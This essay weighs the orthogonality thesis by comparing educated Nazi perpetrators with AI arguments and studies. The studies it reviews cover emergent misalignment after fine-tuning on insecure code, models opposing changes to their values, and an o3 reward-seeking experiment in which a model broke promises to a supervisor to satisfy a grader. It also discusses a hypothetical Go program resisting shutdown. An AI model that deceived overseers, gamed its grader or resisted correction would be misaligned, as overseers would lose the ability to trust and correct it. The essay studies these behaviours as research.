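Armstrong proposes to exploit the variety of instrumental goals. If a designer could take the strange things people do as a means and make them an AI's final goals, the range of possible goals would become much wider. His argument has four steps:

1. A person with a gun to his head will work for almost anything the gunman wants, and he is no less intelligent than before.
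2. Employees of a corporation or bureaucracy do much the same for money, including tasks as extreme as organising a genocide.
3. A designer could put both parties into one AI. A simple part would measure progress towards some aim and punish failure, while an intelligent part would want above all to avoid the punishment.
4. The whole system would then pursue that aim intelligently, whatever it was, as long as the simple part could measure it.

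The first two steps rest on human evidence, and history supports them reasonably well. Ohlendorf did not want his command, yet he ran it for a year. The functionary Arendt and Hilberg describe would be an even better example. The historians' dispute therefore matters to both claims, because an official who organises murder for his salary does little for the possibility claim but is just what Armstrong needs for his second step, while a convinced believer supports the possibility claim but does little for that step.

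The third and fourth steps are claims about design, so examples of obedient officials cannot establish them, however many there are. Armstrong claims only that the aim could be anything *measurable*, but a clever subordinate can raise the measurement without advancing the aim. The intelligent part acts to avoid punishment, so it will do whatever satisfies the measuring part, which may be much less intelligent. The human evidence illustrates this problem. Ohlendorf testified that his subordinates had sometimes reported killings that other units had carried out, and he estimated that double counting made up 15% to 20% of his unit's total. In 1943 Himmler complained to SS generals about untruthful reports.

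The aim also may not be a final goal, because the intelligent part would have no reason to continue if someone disconnected the punishing part. Armstrong answers that an intelligent part resembling a human being would soon adopt the aim as its own, as some hostages side with their captors, and the designer could then remove the punishment.

This reply brings the argument back to human evidence, and Wildt's leaders may give it some support, since they had not planned genocide as students and many later pursued it with enthusiasm. Hans Rössner's hostility to Jewish culture even seems to have outlived the organisation that once rewarded it. Arndt reports that Rössner decided not to reprint Arendt's book on Eichmann five weeks after her death, some thirty years after the regime fell. He may have been protecting himself, since a book about a former colleague could have drawn attention to his own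 past. In any case, these men had been antisemites before they joined the SS, so their aims did not have to change much, and their example doesn't show that people would come to want something they had never had any reason to care about.

### An arbitrary goal

Bostrom gives examples of goals that are remote from human motives. An AI's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. It would seek safety or allies only if they helped it count or calculate. He thinks such an AI would be easier to create than one with human-like values, though he notes that the thesis itself does not imply that giving a machine any particular goal would be easy.

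A perpetrator with a similarly arbitrary goal might have people shot so that the population of every town became a prime number, while feeling no hatred or fear and expecting no reward. Nobody in Wildt's study or among the Nuremberg defendants seems to have been anything like this.

Shared evolution is probably one reason the perpetrators' aims were not arbitrary. Another is that mass killing takes a great deal of cooperation. Ohlendorf had several hundred men, and the army lent trucks, fuel and drivers for the executions at Simferopol in the Crimea. A leader can get this help by appealing to fear, loyalty or greed, because other people have those motives too. Hardly anyone would help him for the sake of an arbitrary goal, such as one involving prime numbers. So if a few people do have arbitrary final goals, they are unlikely to end up organising atrocities, and their absence among the perpetrators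 is only weak evidence that no such people exist. They are more likely to be found among people whose obsessions require no help.

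## From human cases to artificial minds

The last step of the argument from educated perpetrators goes from human beings to minds of every kind. Historians cannot justify this step by finding more perpetrators, because even a complete list of human goals, including those of people who never needed anyone's help, would describe only one species.

### When a human finding carries over

A finding about how ability and goals are related in people applies to machines if the same causes link ability and goals in machines. It can also apply if the causes differ in a known way that researchers can correct for. Doctors make this kind of correction when they scale an adult's drug dose to a child's weight, but it fails if the child's liver processes the drug differently.

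Such a correction is partly possible for the Swedish conscripts. Comparing brothers roughly halved the association between low intelligence and violent crime. Machines have no childhood home, so the part of the association due to what brothers share should not carry over to them. The rest might arise because more intelligent people understand consequences better, as an intelligent machine also would, or because they have good jobs and fear prison, which would not apply to a machine. Nobody has separated these explanations, so we can't tell how much of the rest would carry over.

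The opposite finding, that clever people are no kinder than anyone else, would be just as hard to apply to machines. The reason for it might be that evolution gave nearly everybody the same few motives, and intelligence helps people act on them without changing them. A machine gets its abilities and its goals, if it has any, from the same training, which might link them closely, for better or worse, even if they are unrelated in people.

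The no-correlation claim must also specify a population, and for AI models, developers decide what that population contains. If the firms with the most capable models also spent the most on making them safe, capability and good conduct would be correlated among released models. A government that built very capable models for sabotage could weaken that correlation within a year. Neither case would show that intelligence itself had any effect on goals.

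### Crime and rockets

Commenters on an online forum have argued over whether the link between intelligence and lower crime counts against the orthogonality thesis. One thinks that defenders of the thesis have neglected criminology, and argues that if more intelligent people commit less crime, anyone who thinks intelligence and values are unrelated in machines should explain why people are different. Another replied that bigger rockets also tend to be safer. The Saturn V Moon rocket had a better record than the small rockets of start-up companies, but nobody should hastily build a rocket a hundred times its size and expect it to be safe.

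The first commenter answered that big rockets are safer because their explosions cost more, so their builders test them more. The commenter added that nothing similar explains why cleverer people would be safer.

This answer is a large concession, because if testing is what makes big rockets safe, we have no reason to think an enormous untested rocket is safe. In people, the equivalent of testing would be a cause of good behaviour that usually accompanies intelligence but need not, such as a good job. A machine could share intelligent people's better understanding of consequences, but knowing that an action will hurt someone prevents harm only if the agent would rather not hurt anyone.

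Extrapolation is also a problem. Two standard statistical curves, the logistic and the probit, fit the Swedish conviction rates closely. For a man ten standard deviations above average in ability, the logistic curve gives a roughly 1 in 50,000 chance of conviction, and the probit curve gives less than 1 in 20 million. No such man exists, so no data can show which curve is right, if either is.

### What a single case can refute

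Even without generalizing from humans to machines, one intelligent, murderous official is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees decency in every possible mind, because human minds are among the possible ones.

A defender can keep the claim by saying that decency becomes certain only above some level of intelligence that no human has reached. One writer who doubts the orthogonality thesis argues that clever psychopaths prove little, because people often fail to act on what they know and still disagree about philosophical questions that a far greater intelligence would settle. No list of humans could refute this version of the claim, but its defender needs some reason, independent of the human record, for setting the threshold above everyone who has ever lived.

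### Machines that could exist

Most of Armstrong's paper concerns machines rather than scientists who did wrong. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, though computable approximations to it exist. AIXI plans the same way for every reward, so its method of planning doesn't favour kind goals over cruel ones.

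To get from this ideal to a real machine, Armstrong imagines an agent with AIXI's impossible resources and some goal G, which tries to design the best machine for pursuing G that could run in our universe. If it succeeds, such a machine can exist even though its designer can't. Someone who denies the thesis must therefore say that for some goal the designer would fail, that a human society would also fail even with a million years, huge resources and a strong wish to succeed, and that no training or evolution could produce the machine either. Armstrong points out that the later claims follow from the first, so listing them adds no independent support, even though they sound extraordinary together.

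*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* challenges the AIXI ideal itself, arguing that possible outcomes in the real world multiply too fast for any physical computer to evaluate them all, so an intelligent agent needs values to pick out what is relevant. This is a good objection to treating AIXI as a blueprint, but it does less to undermine the thesis that intelligence and values are independent, because cruel values can direct attention as well as kind ones do. Eichmann, for example, knew which railway timetables were relevant to deporting Jews.

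Another of Armstrong's arguments uses an oracle, by which he means a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. He connects it to a machine of ordinary ability with goal G:

1. The ordinary machine lists the actions open to it.
2. It asks the oracle what each action would lead to.
3. It takes the action whose result best serves G.

The pair is then superintelligent and pursues G, whatever G is. Anyone who denies the thesis must deny that the oracle could be built, although every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions. An opponent might reply that a sufficiently intelligent oracle would understand how its answers would be used and refuse to give them. That reply assumes that great predictive ability leads to moral goals, which is the point in dispute.

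Armstrong does not think these arguments show which machines people will build. Developers will probably aim at a narrow range of goals, and he draws the practical lesson that they cannot count on a machine's intelligence to give it good goals.

Dung asks what a superintelligence would do once it had a bad goal. Suppose its only final goal is G, and G has nothing to do with morality. Even if the system knows that G is wrong and can change its goals, giving up G would make G less likely to come about, so the change would be a mistake by the only standard the system uses. Dung compares this to wanting one's own football team to win. Someone who stopped wanting that might join the other side, which would hurt the team's chances.

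He limits the argument to "most situations", and exceptions are easy to invent. For example, someone might credibly offer to bring about a great deal of G if the machine adopted a different goal. The argument also doesn't cover how often machines would acquire bad goals, or whether developers could retrain them. Dung gives tentative reasons to expect the thesis to hold for systems built with methods like reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

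### Reflection and moral truth

Some philosophers expect a superintelligence to question its goals. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard case for catastrophic AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control assumes general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. A generally intelligent agent can also ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. For example, an adult playing chess with a child may decide to lose because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it.

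Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary, vastly improved program for the board game Go. To be dangerous, the program must realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Yet it must never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing its opponent because stabbing hurts. They see no principled reason why its thinking would reach the first two conclusions but not the last two.

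Dung answers that it need not stop. The program can have all of these thoughts and still choose its actions by whether they help it win.

Müller and Cannon also appeal to the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Like any other finding about humans, this has to meet the same conditions before it can be applied to machines. People have many final goals and, as Müller and Cannon note, often reflect when two of them conflict. A man who neglects his children for his career can change course because he cares about both. A machine with a similar mixture of goals might well revise some of them, but a machine with only one final goal would have no other final goal that could conflict with it.

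They consider two ways to rescue the case for catastrophic risk. One is to hold that no goal is better than any other, so reflection on goals is an illusion. The other is to hold that a machine could know what is right and lack the motivation to do it. They fairly ask people who warn about AI to defend such assumptions openly. But they dispute the case for catastrophe while accepting the thesis for instrumental intelligence, the kind Bostrom specified.

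Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, have a more direct objection. Some of them expect an intelligent machine to discover moral truths much as it would discover truths of mathematics. For this to make the machine good, three things have to hold:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. Discovering them would change what the agent does.

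Philosophers have argued about the first claim for centuries, and Armstrong deliberately does not address it. The thesis can be true even if the first two claims are, because the third is a separate claim about motivation. Some realists support the third by holding that a moral judgment necessarily motivates whoever makes it. Dung rejects this version of the objection, arguing that even if every moral judgment brought some motivation, a stronger desire could outweigh it, as happens to people who know they should not be having an affair.

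The realist may reply that only humans have this kind of weakness and a fully rational machine would not. This reply makes obedience to moral truth part of what "rational" means, whereas Bostrom's thesis concerns only skill at planning and prediction.

### Language models and human text

Bostrom and Armstrong wrote about machines whose goals a designer would choose. Today's language models don't match that description well, because developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of human writing. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, these models lack the evolved drives for survival and dominance but absorb human values along with human knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that language models' high degree of moral understanding makes them less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction.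 For example, any current model could explain why an agent should not collect keys and ignore the chests they open.

Moral understanding does not determine which goals a model pursues, and human writing contains vicious values as well as decent ones. The Nuremberg trial records include the words of both the judges and Ohlendorf, and a model could learn to continue either. Later training strongly influences which it imitates.

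Findings about humans may carry over to language models more readily than to other machines, because language models imitate human writing rather than because they share our evolution. If writers usually portray clever people as considerate, a model might learn to associate intelligence with consideration, whether or not they go together in life. It could also pick up the selection effects in the historical record, because its training text presumably contains far more about murderous scholars than about murderous policemen who left no papers.

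### Changing a model's training

Researchers can change one part of a model's training, leave the rest alone and compare the results, which no historian could do with an official. In the best-known experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and trained it further on computer code with security flaws. According to Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and advocating human eradication.

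Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour "emergent misalignment". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports rates of about 20% in GPT-4o and 50% in the later GPT-4.1. Other harmful material can have a similar effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that further training on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers in the open model Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7%.

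Domingues and colleagues also measured ability, because such results would be less interesting if the extra training had simply made the models less capable. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 altered models, and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with dangerous activities. They left out test questions that were too close to the subject of the training. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers, and these models' behaviour barely changed.

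They express each change as a share of the room there was for the behaviour to get worse:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model behaved badly in 10% of its answers before the training and 37.5% afterwards, the shift would be 0.275 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.31. Each model's name below includes its size in billions of adjustable parameters, and some names also include a version number.

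| Model | Average shift towards bad behaviour | Change in ability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Llama-3.3-70B behaved much worse after the training but did almost as well as before on tests of science, arithmetic and following instructions. This comes close to showing directly that roughly the same ability can accompany very different conduct. The demonstration is imperfect because the share of coherent answers fell by 11 percentage points for Llama and 27 for Qwen3-8B, and the researchers scored only coherent answers for bad behaviour. A kind of survivorship therefore affects the behaviour scores too.

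Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its shift, whereas *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes misalignment as increasing with size. The rank correlation for the eight models in the table is about −0.12. With so few models, it would have to be above about 0.74 or below about −0.74 to be statistically significant, so the table is not evidence that size has no effect. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may also have a technical cause, since the training method reached fewer parts of that model than of the others.

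Researchers disagree about why the bad behaviour spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to characters that a model has already learned to portray. When the researchers blocked, throughout the harmful training, the patterns of internal activity linked to such a character, the rate of misaligned answers was zero, compared with 27.7% without blocking. Blocking the same number of random patterns resulted in a rate of 27.5%.

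In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a question drew a more harmful answer if the original model represented it similarly to the harmful training data. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average rank correlation between distance from the data and harmfulness was −0.73. Changing only the format of the training examples, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced the effect by about half on average. They reject the idea that the whole model switches to an evil persona.

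On either account, what a model learned earlier shapes the result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the harmful training could predict its alignment scores afterwards. Most of that earlier learning came from human text. A misaligned language model may therefore be more like a bad person than like Bostrom's hypothetical AI whose goal is to count grains of sand, and it is weak evidence about goals far from human ones.

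It is also doubtful that these experiments create final goals. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed enough to correct a misaligned model, but that differences in the length of the training responses largely explained the quick recovery. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could still go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. If a person's aims changed back and forth this easily, most people would doubt that they were deeply held.

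### What models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure values more directly. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model preferred. They asked in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then looked for a set of scores that would predict the choices:

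P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is the average value a model seems to place on an outcome, σ² is how much that value varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average value and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the higher-valued one about 84% of the time.

The scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models' choices were also more consistent, and the largest models chose A over B, B over C and C over A in under 1% of the sampled sets of three options. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models' answers matched their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

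More capable models also had more similar values and were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, but they were more opposed to having their own values changed too. So the claim that ability and values are uncorrelated looks false for this group of models, though this does not mean that ability made them good. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

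Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text made the models' values more alike. If so, the 23 models are not independent cases, and they are poor evidence about how intelligence affects values. The researchers also relied mostly on stated preferences between imaginary outcomes, which may not predict what a model does during a task.

### Telling motives apart

Ohlendorf's motives were hard to identify because several motives would have led to the same conduct. A similar problem arises with models trained with reinforcement learning. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever is rewarded by the grader, the program that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell which the model has learned by watching its behavior.

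Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

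The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. If the late version had been following the leadership's wishes, the pattern would have been reversed. Historians cannot test Ohlendorf this way, because they cannot rerun his career with opposite beliefs about what Berlin rewarded.

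Training for ability can apparently change what a model pursues, in this case for the worse. A second test supports this. The researchers used the same method on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and on a copy that had learned to cheat on programming tests. The grader's supposed preference shifted coding style by an average of 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the copy.

The o3 evidence comes from a single run, however, and Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents many times to get reliable results. Their measure also does not distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval as a final goal from one that pursues it as an instrumental goal, to protect some other aim, so even this unusually good experiment does not identify a model's final goals.

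### Which models and tests get published

People also selected these models, though not through archives or prosecutions. Researchers outside the companies mostly study open models, which the developers have already judged fit to release. Højmark and colleagues could examine unreleased versions of o3 because some of the team work at OpenAI. A company whose model looked worse might not give outside researchers access.

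Results also influence which experiments become known. Suppose 20 teams each train a model on a different narrow dataset, and five of them find that bad behaviour spreads. All five publish, but only three of the other 15 do. Readers will then see the effect in five of eight experiments, or 63%, when the true rate was 25%. Domingues and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reporting all eight of their models, including the one that hardly changed. But they chose 13 datasets that were supposed to produce the effect, so their averages don't measure how often narrow training goes wrong in general. Li and colleagues similarly limited their main test to the 822 of 2,000 candidate questions that had drawn a harmful answer from a model instructed to be evil.

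The scoring adds uncertainty, because the judge is usually another language model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and cut-off rules and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They note that many studies use about 50 test questions and some use fewer than ten. They also trained a small Llama model on harmless but peculiar material. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, and 4.5% after training on toilet-themed answers. A rate of 5% after training on insecure code would therefore mean very little, but the 40.7% for Llama-3.3-70B is much harder to attribute to the judge or to odd training material.
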